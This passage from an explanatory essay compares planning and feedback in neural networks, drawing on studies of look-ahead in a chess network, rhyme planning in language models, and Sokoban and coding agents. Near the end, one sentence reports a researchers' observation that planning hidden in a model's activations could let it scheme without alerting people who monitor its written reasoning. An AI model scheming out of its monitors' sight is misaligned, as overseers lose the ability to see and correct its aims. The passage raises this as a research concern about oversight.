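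Feedback continues while the network carries out its plan. It receives the board as input after each move and removes completed steps from the path channels. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped forcing it to follow a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

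Researchers replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13 per cent. A probe identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

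*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found signs that Leela reasons in parallel.

But a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

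An agent may contain a search process that determines only some of its actions, which is a good reason to test whether an internal plan controls behaviour, as the Sokoban researchers did.

### Choosing a rhyme before the line

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but it may choose a later word before reaching it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before the model began the next. In a test on 25 poems, the researchers activated the feature for a different word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

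The model also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The chosen word therefore works rather like a reference value, because changing it changes the steps that lead to it. Two candidates were active at once, which is a hint of search but doesn't show that the model compared complete lines.

Studies of other models differ on how common this is. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation shapes the words before it. Their largest Qwen-3 model, with 14 billion parameters, passed this test on a simple task, writing "an" because it was going to write "accountant". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom used it to choose the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both behaviours in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

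Part of the disagreement may come from steering. Both groups could make models prepare for a particular word by altering their activations, which shows that the models can do this but not that they usually do.

Planning a rhyme in advance also seems to depend on model size. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear evidence of rhyme information concentrated at the line break only in the largest model tested. Jacopin found no sign of a plan there in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all their activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Small models may select a rhyming word only when they reach the end of the line.

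### Agents that plan in words

Language-model agents can also write down their plans. The agent in *MAGE* (2026) plays Sokoban from a text version of the board. It is instructed to reason step by step about where the boxes and targets are, plan a path for a box, and avoid corners and walls where the box would get stuck. It then chooses its next few moves. Its input includes a record of the current attempt and reflections on earlier ones.

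This arrangement puts planning inside two feedback loops. Within an attempt, the agent can compare the board with what it intended and change its plan. After a failed attempt, it can use the failure to plan the next one differently. A stuck box can't be freed within an attempt, but the agent can try the puzzle again, whereas an agent that deletes the only copy of a file doesn't get a second attempt.

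The number of moves the agent chooses at once also matters. If it chooses five and the first has an unexpected result, the other four may make things worse before the agent can respond. The PCT agent playing Pong had a milder version of this problem when the game held each of its actions for several frames.

Coding agents combine planning and feedback in a similar way. They write a plan, edit a program, run its tests and use the failures to decide what to change. In PCT's terms, the plan sets the intended next result, and a loop compares it with the actual result. A large program requires both, because the agent can't predict every effect of a change and would waste a lot of time making changes at random.

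A model may write a plan without searching for alternatives, by putting down the first plausible route and following it. The text may also omit planning that happens in the activations, as with the rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen point out that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning.

### Which tasks favour feedback and which favour search

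Four features of a task make a large difference to which mechanism works better.

| Feature | Favours feedback | Favours search |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A tracker can move the cursor back | A box in a corner stays there |
| Signs of error | A fielder sees the ball's image speed up early in its flight | A blocked corridor may not matter until many moves later |
| Goals and layouts | A Pong player always has to meet the ball | Each Sokoban level needs a different sequence of pushes |
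| Time before acting | A stumbling robot has to respond at once | A Sokoban player can wait before the first push |

An agent can sometimes avoid irreversible mistakes without search. A missed catch and a stolen meal are both final, but the fielder and the rat can each control something that gives early warning. Search becomes useful when the agent can't currently see any such warning. Some Sokoban mistakes are visible in advance, so a simple rule can keep boxes out of corners. But whether a push will block another box depends on the rest of the solution, so the agent has to work out at least part of that solution before pushing.

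Varied goals favour search only if the variety is hard to compress into a short rule. The three loops for the Tower of Hanoi handle every starting position with one such rule. The Sokoban network's weights contain general rules for extending a path, which it uses to work out a new path for each layout. If the game allowed players to pull boxes, the network would presumably keep planning pushes. A more general planner could use the new rule once someone had explained it.

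More time usually helps search, but with diminishing returns. A larger version of Guez and colleagues' network solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 per cent, but took 10 hours. When there is too little time even for feedback, as in the first moments of a fast reach, an agent has to rely on what it has already learned.

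One task can favour each mechanism at different moments. In Sokoban, the player can usually undo a step by walking back, but often can't undo a push. The network's circles fit this difference well, because they use easily reversed moves to gain time before a push it may not be able to undo.
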